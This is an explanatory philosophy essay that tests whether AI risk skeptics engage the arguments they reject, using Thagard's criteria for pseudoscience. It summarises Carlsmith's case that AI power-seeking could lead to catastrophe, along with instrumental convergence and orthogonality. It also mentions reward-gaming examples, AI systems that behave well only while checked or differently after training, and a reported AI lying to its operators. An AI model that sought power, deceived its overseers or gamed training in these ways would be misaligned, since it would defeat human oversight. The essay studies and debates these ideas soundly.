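# Do AI risk skeptics engage the arguments they reject? Thagard's test of pseudoscience applied to both sides

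## Thagard's test and the argument skeptics are asked to answer

AI risk skeptics think that the central argument for fearing that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy or permanently overpower humanity fails, or that such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, have voiced this fear, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended it in a 2014 book. Risk researchers, meaning people who study or argue for the possibility of AI catastrophe, now work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. Many skeptics still worry about other harms from AI, such as surveillance or discriminatory software.

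AI risk researchers and their skeptics accuse each other of failing to engage with opposing views. Risk researchers complain that skeptics dismiss the argument as science fiction without working through it. Critics of the field reply that risk researchers talk mostly to each other and don't weigh their theory against competing accounts of where AI is going. Both complaints are about a kind of conduct that philosophers of science have considered before, mostly in connection with astrology.

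Bradley Monton, in *Pseudoscience*, describes a pseudoscience as something that is not science but masquerades as science. The philosopher Paul Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, proposed a definition that depends partly on how a community treats rival theories. The rival-engagement test is one question taken from that definition: does a community compare its view with competing views and answer them? A community that fails the test shows the neglect-of-rivals marker. Applying the test to AI risk skeptics requires knowing how much weight Thagard gave this question and what the skeptics are supposed to be answering.

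### Thagard's definition

Earlier attempts to define pseudoscience had looked mainly at the theory. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Astrology is a problem for this criterion because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) points out, it has been tested and thoroughly refuted, so it was falsifiable. Popper replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept the refutation, which already takes people's behavior into account. Imre Lakatos looked at progress instead. He considered a research programme healthy when its new theories make surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating when its supporters only invent theories to fit known facts.

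Thagard kept the idea of progress and added the people. On his definition, a theory or discipline that claims to be scientific is pseudoscientific if and only if both of these hold:

1. The theory has made less progress than its alternatives over a long period, and many of its problems remain unsolved.
2. The people who practise it make little effort to develop the theory so that it could solve those problems. Their community also "shows no concern for attempts to evaluate the theory in relation to others", and it picks and chooses among the results that support or contradict the theory.

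Astrology easily meets the first condition. It has changed little since its classic textbook, Ptolemy's *Tetrabiblos*, was written in the second century. Beko (2012), in *Is Astrology Necessarily a Pseudoscience?*, lists some of the unsolved problems Thagard had in mind. One is the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that has shifted the signs of the zodiac away from the constellations they are named after. Another is how to account for the planets discovered after Ptolemy. Psychology, a rival that also tries to explain personality and behavior, has its faults but has progressed a good deal more than astrology.

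Thagard's second condition concerns the astrologers, who in his account do little to solve astrology's outstanding problems and do not ask whether psychology explains people better. As for selective use of evidence, an article from McGill University describes a matching test in which each astrologer made between zero and three correct matches, with an average of one. The astrologers' federation eventually claimed that astrology may not always give quantifiable results "but it works nonetheless".

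Under Thagard's definition, a theory is pseudoscience only if it meets both conditions. Copernicus and Kepler cast horoscopes, like almost every astronomer of their day. The physicist Kyle Forinash, discussing Thagard's essay on a physics mailing list, notes that the definition does not count this as pseudoscience, because no better theory of personality existed yet and so the first condition did not hold. A stagnant theory is not pseudoscience either while its supporters are working hard to rescue it. Lakatos would still have called such a theory pseudoscience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a major difference between the two philosophers.

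The more useful case for the dispute over AI is a community that ignores rival theories while its own theory is doing well. Chemists who had never read any criticism of their theory and were rude to anyone who brought up an alternative would have bad manners and maybe bad judgment, but chemistry would still be a science. Thagard joined his clauses with "and", so neglecting rivals is not enough to make a field a pseudoscience.

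Monton calls the definition promising but raises two objections. The first is that a theory with no competitor can never count as pseudoscience. Thagard accepted this, and wrote that biorhythms, a fad that derived cycles in people's lives from their dates of birth, were not pseudoscience because no alternative theory dealt with the same subject in more detail. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, together with the way believers respond to it, ought to be enough to call them pseudoscience.

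The second objection is a thought experiment. Suppose that 90 percent of the people behind a failing theory are struggling to fix it, and the other 10 percent are slackers who ignore its rivals. An evil scientist then kills all the hard workers at a conference. On Thagard's definition, the theory has become pseudoscience, though its content hasn't changed. This far-fetched case points to a practical difficulty. Neither AI risk skeptics nor risk researchers have a membership list, so the result of the rival-engagement test will depend heavily on who is counted. Testing the same camp on its philosophy papers and on its social media posts could give opposite results.

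Thagard later gave up on a strict definition, and in 1988 he offered a looser profile of features that pseudosciences typically have. Their practitioners reason by resemblance, as in Beko's example of the old association of reddish Mars with blood and war. They also neglect evidence or use it selectively. Their theories are untidy and full of ad hoc fixes, and the doctrine stagnates. Obliviousness to alternative theories is one feature among several. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria*, which compares the two versions, stresses that the later features hold only "usually". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody seems to have a principled way of weighing the items on such lists against each other. Showing one of these features is therefore little more than a reason to examine a community more closely.

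Thagard also described astrology before criticizing it, and he remarked that it would be "most unfair" to judge it by the daily horoscopes in newspapers. He did this even though he was about to call astrology a pseudoscience and a panel of scientists had publicly condemned it in 1975. Critics of an argument about AI should likewise address its strongest version, the one its informed proponents now defend, with the premises stated as they would accept them. Judging that argument by the plot of *The Terminator* is like judging astrology by newspaper horoscopes.

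### The case for catastrophe

The case for catastrophe is the argument that advanced AI with goals its makers did not intend could permanently disempower or kill humanity. Many people have written versions of it. A good one to use is the report by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, because opponents use it as well. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading formulation before arguing against it, and the short labels below are Thorstad's. Carlsmith's claim is that by 2070:

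1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would allow them to do.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
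3. Alignment Difficulty: building them so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
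6. Catastrophe: that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so Carlsmith can give each a rough probability and multiply the six to estimate the chance that all of them are true. In 2021 his estimate was about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent, and he describes the original estimate as highly unstable.

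Someone who gave each of the six premises a 60 percent chance would also arrive at just under 5 percent, since 0.6 to the sixth power is about 0.047. Someone who fully accepted five premises but gave the other a 1 percent chance would arrive at 1 percent. A skeptic therefore needs to show only that one premise is very unlikely. But a person can also take the case for catastrophe very seriously and still think catastrophe probably won't happen, so telling them that doom is far from certain doesn't answer anything they believe.

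Several ideas that the public associates with AI doom are missing from the list. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers do on an extremely rapid jump in AI abilities, on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. He also tries not to rely on picturing AI as a machine that maximizes one mathematical quantity. He includes the date mostly for vividness and says the main arguments would work without it. A critic who shows that an overnight "intelligence explosion" is implausible may well be right, and may refute another writer's version of the argument, but would not refute Carlsmith's six premises.

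Carlsmith also says he wants to respond to objections raised after the early work on the subject, citing, among others, pieces by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. That counts for something on the rival-engagement test, though citing an objection is not the same as answering it. He is also fairly critical of his own side's favorite analogy, that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of how they build AI.

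*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and spells out the further assumption that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well in training and differently afterwards.

Alignment Difficulty probably needs the most explaining to a newcomer, who may wonder why anyone would build a machine with the wrong goals. Risk researchers usually give two reasons, and Thorstad sets out both before disputing how far they apply.

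The first reason is that developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train a system by rewarding something easier to measure. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on its end. The second reason is that a system can do well in training while learning a goal that only happened to coincide with success there. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek out keys for their own sake. In places with lots of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

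Both are toy examples, and nobody worries about a hoard of virtual keys. Instrumental convergence is the step in the argument that connects a slightly wrong goal with an attempt to take power from humans.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. Thorstad quotes the standard statement of the thesis, which Bostrom gave in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals because they raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

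A novelist, a missionary and a smuggler want different things, but all three can use money, so you could predict that they will try to get some even if you knew nothing else about them. Risk researchers think power works the same way for AI systems. A system assigned to cure cancer and one assigned to run a railway have unrelated final goals, but both will fail if somebody switches them off halfway through, and both could do more with extra computers.

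Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technology because a capable system with a problematic goal and a reason to hold on to power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Thorstad's objection begins with the same example of money. He agrees that money would help him reach many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

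- Some things, power among them, would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with existentially catastrophic results.

The first claim is close to common sense. The case for catastrophe requires the third, which is far stronger. In Thorstad's view, several well-known statements of the thesis establish or assert only the first claim, then assume or argue that the second follows.

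Risk researchers can reply that Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, and that Alignment Difficulty is the claim that an AI system may lack such values or hold them too weakly. The two premises therefore depend on each other. If developers can reliably give AI systems something like ordinary human scruples, the usefulness of power is no more alarming in an AI system than in a person. If they can't, Thorstad's comparison with himself is much less reassuring. A skeptic who takes on the strongest version of the argument has to address how severe misalignment is likely to be, not just observe that humans want power too.

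### The kinds of skeptic

AI risk skeptics differ a lot in which premises they attack. The groups below overlap, and individuals don't always fit their group's usual pattern.

Technical optimists deny Alignment Difficulty, and usually Disempowerment, because they expect ordinary engineering to keep AI safe as people notice early failures and gradually fix them. Present-harm critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. They often don't address the later premises, though some deny Possibility because they think the technology is much less capable than its sellers claim.

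Academic philosophers dispute premises across the whole list. Thorstad challenges Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking by arguing against instrumental convergence. He says others have questioned whether the necessary technology is feasible by 2070, or whether the most troubling kinds of disempowerment will occur. One could even deny Catastrophe, for example by arguing that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans.

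Skeptical forecasters seldom rule out any premise. They tend to expect Possibility to come true later than risk researchers do, and they give Disempowerment a very low probability. Industry and political figures mostly don't address any of the six premises and talk instead about the costs of regulation or the danger of falling behind a competitor. When they do address the argument, they often deny Power-Seeking on the grounds that machines are tools and don't want anything.

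Critics don't always need to dispute one of Carlsmith's premises. A present-harm critic who argues only that regulators should spend this year on biased hiring software can do so without refuting him. If the same critic also says that the extinction risk is imaginary, that claim implies that at least one of the six premises is false or very improbable, and it is fair to ask which one.

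## Whether the test can fairly be applied to people who reject a theory

Thagard aimed his test at astrologers, who promote a theory, but most AI risk skeptics reject one, so it isn't obvious that the test should apply to them. Thagard's example does include a precedent for judging how people reject a theory. When a large group of scientists publicly rejected astrology, two well-known writers criticized the way they did it, though neither writer defended modern astrology.

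### The scientists against astrology

In the autumn of 1975, the American magazine *The Humanist* published "Objections to Astrology", a one-page statement signed by 186 scientists, eighteen of them Nobel Prize winners. The signers said there was no scientific foundation for the idea that the positions of the planets influence people's personality or destiny. Two longer articles accompanied the statement, one by the astronomer Bart Bok and one by Lawrence Jerome. Loxton (2015) recounts in *Carl Sagan and the Dangers of Skepticism* that the organizers also mailed the statement to newspapers across the country.

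The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a persistent critic of the authority of science, thought the document was a disgrace. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he asked why anyone with arguments would need 186 signatures. He added in a footnote that the BBC had tried to interview some of the Nobel laureates, who declined because they had never studied astrology and didn't know its details. He gives no source for this story and it concerns only some of the laureates, so it is weak evidence about the whole group. It certainly doesn't describe Bok, since *Astrology*, an editorial that a philosophy journal ran soon after the statement appeared, credits him with patiently ruling out gravity and radiation as possible astrological forces.

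The editorial criticizes the statement itself more harshly. The signatories deplored the public's "unquestioning acceptance" of what astrologers say, but they asked readers to accept a bare assertion because of who had signed it.

Feyerabend also considered the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century handbook on witchcraft, better scholarship than the scientists' statement, because its authors knew their opponents' positions, described them correctly and argued against them. If he was right about that, the *Malleus* would do well on the rival-engagement test even though its claims about witches were false, so people can answer their rivals carefully and still be wrong.

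Critics can be right to reject a theory even if they fail to answer the arguments for it. Feyerabend tried to show that the scientists who signed a statement against astrology had overlooked evidence in their own fields. He wrote that the positions of the planets affect activity on the Sun, which in turn affects radio reception on Earth, and that one researcher had found a lunar rhythm in potatoes kept under constant conditions. Even if all of this held up, it wouldn't be evidence that people born under Scorpio are secretive. Feyerabend said he wasn't defending astrology as most astrologers practise it. He thought it had stagnated, and that the scientists had failed to raise that objection. Thagard's paper, published the same year, mentions the scientists' objections in its opening lines and makes stagnation one of the two conditions in its definition of pseudoscience.

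In *The Demon-Haunted World*, the astronomer Carl Sagan explains why he refused to sign the statement even though he thought astrology had no validity whatever. He found the tone authoritarian and most of the reasons irrelevant. The statement's supporters objected that astrology began in superstition, but so did chemistry, medicine and astronomy. They speculated about why people believe in it, which has no bearing on whether it works. They also stressed that it had no known mechanism. Sagan considered this relevant but unconvincing by itself, because continental drift had no known mechanism either when Alfred Wegener proposed it, and the great geophysicists who dismissed the idea were wrong.

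A critic could make all three of these moves against the case for catastrophe. Tracing the fear of AI back to old stories about robots, or psychoanalyzing the people who have it, doesn't address any of Carlsmith's six premises. It is much better to ask how exactly a computer would overpower humanity, though the lack of a detailed answer wouldn't show that it can't happen.

A fair answer to a theory can evidently be short. Sagan would have signed a statement that described the main tenets of astrology and refuted them, and he sketches one in a single paragraph. He points out that different astrologers cast very different horoscopes from the same birth data, and that astrology fails when people test it on identical twins.

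It can also be thorough. In 1784, Louis XVI of France appointed two commissions to investigate animal magnetism, a vital force that the physician Franz Mesmer claimed to use in healing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes the work of one of them, whose members included Benjamin Franklin. They ran controlled experiments, designed largely by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, in which neither the subjects nor the investigators knew who was getting the real treatment. Neither commission found any evidence for Mesmer's claims. Their job was to judge another person's theory, not to promote one of their own, and they did it by testing what he said. (Mesmerism stayed popular for decades anyway.)

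How people reject a theory matters most to outsiders who have to rely on their judgment. If 186 scientists had each looked into astrology separately, their agreement would be strong evidence, but if they were all relying on the same general knowledge of physics, the last 185 signatures would add very little to the first. Similarly, when a famous computer scientist calls AI risk nonsense, how much weight this deserves depends a lot on whether the scientist has examined the argument.

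### Doubt, denial and the burden of proof

In a 1987 editorial in Zetetic Scholar, a small journal he edited about claims of the paranormal, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi argued that skepticism properly means doubt. Someone who doubts a claim says only that nobody has proved it, and so has nothing to prove, but anyone who says the claim is false has made a claim too and has to support it. Truzzi called people who deny things while calling themselves skeptics "pseudo-skeptics", and complained that they often act as if they had no burden of proof.

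Truzzi's main example comes from experiments on psychic powers. If a critic shows that the subject of an experiment had a chance to cheat, the experiment becomes much weaker evidence. But the critic hasn't shown that the subject did cheat, let alone that psychic powers don't exist. Truzzi thought critics too often concluded from the possibility of cheating that it must have happened, though he allowed for exceptions, such as a subject with a record of fraud.

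Something similar can happen with evidence about AI. Suppose researchers report that an AI system lied to its operators, and a critic then shows that the researchers' instructions practically told it to lie. The experiment no longer supports much, but the critic would need a further argument to conclude that AI systems won't lie to their operators.

Truzzi also criticized believers. In Zetetic Scholar he recalls how Cesare Lombroso defended a medium by arguing that the existence of wigs doesn't disprove the existence of real hair. That's true, but a person can repeat it after every exposed fraud. A risk researcher does much the same thing if they respond to each failed argument by saying that AI might be dangerous for some other reason.

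AI risk skeptics include both doubters and deniers, and the same person often switches between the two. Someone who says "Carlsmith hasn't shown that alignment is difficult" is expressing a doubt, while someone who says "Alignment will turn out to be easy" is making a claim about the world. "The chance of catastrophe is well below 1 percent" is also a claim, and a fairly precise one, though it may sound like modest doubt. Someone who was only withholding judgment would have no reason to prefer 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

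Truzzi's rule could be too strict for people who deny things. Most of us deny that there are ghosts without having done any experiments, and that seems fine. Sagan gives part of the reason when he says that an objection carries great weight if the theory violates well-established laws of physics. Background knowledge is then enough to meet the burden of proof. Skeptics about AI can't meet it this way for most of Carlsmith's premises, since no known law of physics prevents a machine from being better than people at strategy or persuasion.

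In *How connected are the major forms of irrationality?* (2018), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson divides pseudoscience into two forms. One is the promotion of a deviant theory, as in astrology and homeopathy. The other is what he calls science denial, in which people go well beyond rejecting a theory and put most of their effort into defeating an established part of science, such as climate science or the link between tobacco and disease. He says that both forms neglect refuting information, cherry-pick data and tend towards conspiracy theories. Science deniers also specialise in claiming that there is a scientific controversy when there isn't one, as opponents of the theory of relativity were already doing in the 1930s.

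A community can therefore go badly wrong purely in the way it opposes something. But AI risk skeptics aren't science deniers in Hansson's sense, because denial requires an established body of science to deny, and the case for catastrophe isn't one. Experts disagree enormously about how likely catastrophe is, so nobody has to fake a controversy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of skepticism: philosophical doubt about things people usually take for granted, criticism of pseudoscience, and opposition to a scientific consensus. AI risk skeptics might belong to the second kind if AI risk research is a pseudoscience, which is in dispute.

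Hansson's account of good conduct is more useful here than the label. He treats science as one of several practices for finding out facts, alongside police investigations, jury deliberations and the tracking of antelope by hunters in the Kalahari. In all of them, people have to take substantial criticism seriously and accept good information regardless of who supplies it. He gives the example of a couple searching their house for keys that they think must be indoors, because one of them used them to get in. Then a new neighbor rings the bell and tells them that the keys are still in the front door. It didn't matter that the neighbor was a stranger, and it wouldn't have mattered whether the couple were defending a theory about the keys or attacking one.

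### What skeptics ask of risk researchers

Critics of AI risk research want its claims to be peer reviewed and falsifiable. They also want risk researchers to answer people outside the field.

The demand for peer review has some basis. Carlsmith's report came from a grantmaker rather than a journal, and Hansson lists an inability to publish in peer-reviewed journals among the traits that both forms of pseudoscience share. But choosing to publish elsewhere is different from being unable to pass peer review. A report can also receive serious criticism without going through a journal, as Carlsmith's did from Thorstad.

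Testability is harder to assess because nobody can check in advance whether AI will have disempowered humanity by 2070. Researchers can check some of the premises behind that prediction, such as whether systems learn goals their developers didn't intend. The experiments with the Lego brick and the keys were small steps toward testing that premise.

Thorstad complains that writers on instrumental convergence go from a weak claim to a much stronger one. He wants an argument for the stronger claim, because the conclusion depends on it.

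Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the AI safety community's ways of attracting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They trace this through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. If the same people introduce newcomers to the argument, help them find jobs and judge their work, an outsider's objection may never get a proper hearing. The natural remedy is scrutiny by people who don't share the field's convictions or depend on its money.

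All of this is reasonable, but it doesn't apply only to people who are afraid of AI. Technical optimists predict that developers will notice early failures and fix them. Researchers can also test this prediction, by checking whether developers who find a fault remove it or just make it harder to see. Present-harm critics have their own conferences, funders and friends. A skeptic who writes only opinion columns has also avoided peer review. Thorstad's demand also applies to anyone who concludes that AI will turn out all right because earlier technologies did, without defending that inference.

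### Four objections to turning the demands round

A skeptic might answer that applying the test to skeptics is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), the fallacy of meeting a criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault. A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking is dangerous. Likewise, if AI risk research lacks proper outside review, this remains true however badly its critics behave. The objection works against any risk researcher who brings up the skeptics' behavior to change the subject. It doesn't work against someone who wants to know how both groups behave, because the skeptics' behavior is then part of the question.

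Another objection is that doubters have no theory of their own. Thagard asked whether a community tries to evaluate its theory in relation to others, so the rival-engagement test shouldn't be used on people who only doubt. But many of the skeptics who speak in public do have a theory. Technical optimists predict that ordinary engineering will keep up with the dangers as AI develops. People who say that machines are tools and don't want anything have a theory about what AI systems are. Some present-harm critics say that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive. That may be a good theory of why people believe in the risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is real.

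Even the claim that catastrophe is very unlikely is a forecast that competes with other forecasts. Some skeptics call the whole idea ridiculous, then retreat to saying they are merely not convinced when someone asks for their reasons. They are entitled to either position. But if they want to be exempt from the test because they are only expressing doubt, they should also limit themselves to doubt when nobody is asking for their reasons.

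Skeptics seem to find it most natural to object that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the startling claim. Truzzi, in *On the Extraordinary*, expressed this as "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." The rule is good within limits, and it means that skeptics can reject an argument that AI is unsafe without proving that AI is safe. But he says in the same passage that how much evidence a claim needs depends partly on a person's prior view of the world. Few claims are more startling than that humans will lose control over the future, but some people would find it just as startling if humans built machines that outperformed them at science, strategy and persuasion, and stayed comfortably in charge of them. In his Zetetic Scholar editorial, Truzzi also points out that debunkers' explanations can be extraordinary, such as the suggestion that a UFO was a giant plasma.

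The burden of proof also doesn't excuse anyone from listening. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, but the jury has to hear it before finding the proof inadequate. Once risk researchers have offered an argument, saying that the burden is on them doesn't answer it.

The burden of proof also doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that precautions against an environmental hazard can be legitimate when the evidence for it is valid but not yet sufficient, as opposed to when there is no valid evidence at all. Someone who thinks there is no valid evidence for an AI catastrophe needs to look at the evidence offered to find out whether that is true.

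Finally, nobody has time to answer every fringe idea. Sagan, who was more patient with such ideas than most scientists, agreed that everyone has to draw the line somewhere. He guessed that perhaps 1 percent of the ideas that look just like pseudoscience will turn out to be right, which is a reason to study some of them, but not all. Answering them properly is also hard. Sagan argued against Immanuel Velikovsky's popular theory of planetary near-collisions in ancient times, and Loxton reports that some of Sagan's fellow skeptics thought he hadn't been careful enough in his research.

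This is the best of the four objections, and it excuses a lot of people. A chip designer who has never read Carlsmith hasn't done anything wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tom Settle argued that science is set apart by the critical attitude built into its institutions, and that it's a mistake to demand the same attitude from every scientist. By that standard, a community of skeptics does well enough if some of its members answer the strongest version of the argument and the rest can point to their answers. Loxton quotes Sagan complaining that his colleagues often dismissed absurd beliefs instantly but never put their reasons in print. The excuse is weaker for people who have chosen to write about AI risk, since anyone who publishes an article calling an idea worthless has already found time for it.

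### When people may ignore a theory

Those replies assume that the case for catastrophe isn't just another fringe idea, and a skeptic can reasonably ask why it isn't. The philosopher Daniel Rothbart separated the question of how to test a theory from whether the theory deserves testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a theory deserves testing only if it explains what its rival already explains and has testable implications that are inconsistent with the rival's.

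One rival of the case for catastrophe is the view that AI is a technology like any other. Its main success is that it fits the historical record, in which people have usually managed to live with dangerous inventions by having accidents and then making improvements. Risk researchers have to explain why this wouldn't continue. Carlsmith tries to do so by contrasting AI with a nuclear meltdown, which doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. His argument addresses the right problem, though you may find it unpersuasive.

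The two views also lead to different expectations about the near future. If AI is like other technologies, unintended behavior should become rarer or easier to catch as engineers gain experience. If the case for catastrophe is right, more capable systems should often be better at behaving well only while somebody is checking. A long run of either result ought to change some minds, though neither would prove that humanity is or isn't doomed.

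High stakes alone don't make a theory worth considering, because anybody can make up a disaster of any size. It matters more that informed people outside the movement take the theory seriously, as a number of prominent AI researchers do here, and that it doesn't conflict with established science. The case for AI catastrophe does much better on both counts than astrology did in 1975. This doesn't make it true, but skeptics who publicly call it false and want to be believed should have an answer to it.

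That could change if skeptics published a detailed refutation of the strongest version of the argument, defenders had years to reply but came up with nothing new, and the researchers who once worried about AI lost interest. Skeptics could then cite the refutation and move on, as astronomers do with astrology. The argument would come close to meeting Thagard's first condition, a long record of falling behind the alternatives. Skeptics could also reasonably ignore a version that its own defenders had given up, although people disagree about which text now represents the strongest version.

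### A scale for the level of engagement

Texts can engage with a rival argument a little or a lot, and a pass or fail grade would hide most of the interesting differences. The scale below therefore runs from 0 to 4. It was created for this reference and doesn't come from Thagard or any other philosopher. The example sentences are invented, but each could appear in an article by an AI risk skeptic.

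| Level | What the text does with the rival argument | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't mention it | "The big question about AI is how to retrain the workers it replaces." |
| 1 | Only gives it a label | "The idea that AI will wipe us out is science fiction." |
| 2 | Answers a weak or outdated version | "No computer can make itself a million times smarter overnight, because new chip factories take years to build, so we can relax." |
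| 3 | States the premises fairly and contests one | "Carlsmith thinks that AI systems with unintended goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but a system trained on short tasks may never form goals that reach beyond them." |
| 4 | Also answers the defenders' replies | "Defenders reply that companies will pay more for systems with long-term goals, but a company can get the same work from a series of short tasks and have people check each one." |

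The level 2 sentence makes a sensible point about chip factories, but it gets a low score because Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an overnight jump in intelligence. The level 4 sentence assumes that the text has already done what level 3 requires. It might also be wrong, since people may not be able to check work that a system does better than they can. The scale measures whether a text answers an argument, not whether the answer is correct, so whoever wrote the level 1 sentence could still turn out to be right about the future.

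A low score isn't always a fault. An article about retraining workers doesn't need to discuss extinction, so level 0 is fine there, but it would be a problem in a book presented as an assessment of every major risk from AI. Politeness doesn't affect the score, so a rude essay can still reach level 4.

The documents from 1975 show how this works in practice. The one-page statement offers a reason of sorts, that the forces exerted by stars and planets at birth can't shape anyone's future. This puts it around level 2, because an astrologer need not believe that ordinary physical forces are involved. Bok's article has the same weakness, though he argues the point properly. Sagan's paragraph reaches level 3 because he criticizes how astrologers actually cast horoscopes, including their failure to account for the slow shift of the constellations. Many astrologers reply that their signs mark the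 seasons and were never meant to follow the constellations. Sagan would have had to address that reply to reach level 4.

The scale also applies to risk researchers. A researcher is at level 3 if they state the technical optimists' reasons for expecting gradual correction and then argue that some failures will leave no time to correct anything. One who writes that skeptics are all in denial or paid by the industry is at level 1.

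## Scholarly critiques of the case for catastrophe

Academic papers give AI risk skeptics the space to answer the case for catastrophe properly, but the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think few have used it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they observed that risk researchers publish books and journal articles, while their critics mostly use opinion pieces, interviews and social media. They wrote that "hardly any scholarly publications" set out the skeptical position rigorously and systematically. They named one exception, a paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and devoted their own article to reconstructing arguments from the popular press.

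If Swoboda and colleagues are right, skeptics who haven't answered the argument themselves have few good answers to point to.

### How scarce the critiques are

The claim was already too strong in 2025. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, had attacked one of the classic arguments for AI doom. Swoboda and colleagues summarize one of his blog posts, but their introduction doesn't list this paper as an exception. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) had criticized Bostrom's account of how machine intelligence would grow. Thorstad also cites critics, going back to 1964, who doubted that "general intelligence" is a clear idea or that machines would have it any time soon.

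An appendix to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists about ten critiques of the intelligence explosion alone. Several are by Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic AI risk researchers, so not every critique comes from a skeptic.

Swoboda and colleagues have a better case if they mean complete rival positions. Most of the papers discussed below dispute only one step in the argument. That is a valid way to refute it, but it doesn't tell you what the critic expects to happen instead.

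### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, begin by reconstructing the argument they reject:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon call the second premise the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for it. Two axes of a graph are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so you can't infer a point's position on one from its position on the other. Bostrom's wording is a bit more careful than theirs. He claimed only that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. They quote his statement in full before shortening it.

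They think both premises are true, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Similarly, rivers have banks and banks lend money, but it doesn't follow that rivers have something that lends money.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, where Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second premise, they argue, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching whatever goal the agent already has. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the word in the same sense, so they try each meaning in turn.

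If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to question its goals too.

Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo play Go better than any human but threaten nobody, because they never take into account anything outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to start taking into account its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle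 to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the general has more than instrumental intelligence, and they see no reason why it would not also consider its own goals.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary super-AlphaGo. The story of AI doom requires it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". This limit on its thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

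Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to rescue the argument. A risk researcher could say that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection would find nothing to correct. Müller and Cannon reply that risk researchers neither state nor defend this assumption. Alternatively, the machine might understand that its goal was wrong but not care. They grant that this is possible, but say it raises hard questions, including whether moral insight can exist without any motivation to act on it.

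They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They accept that very capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage, and they add that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

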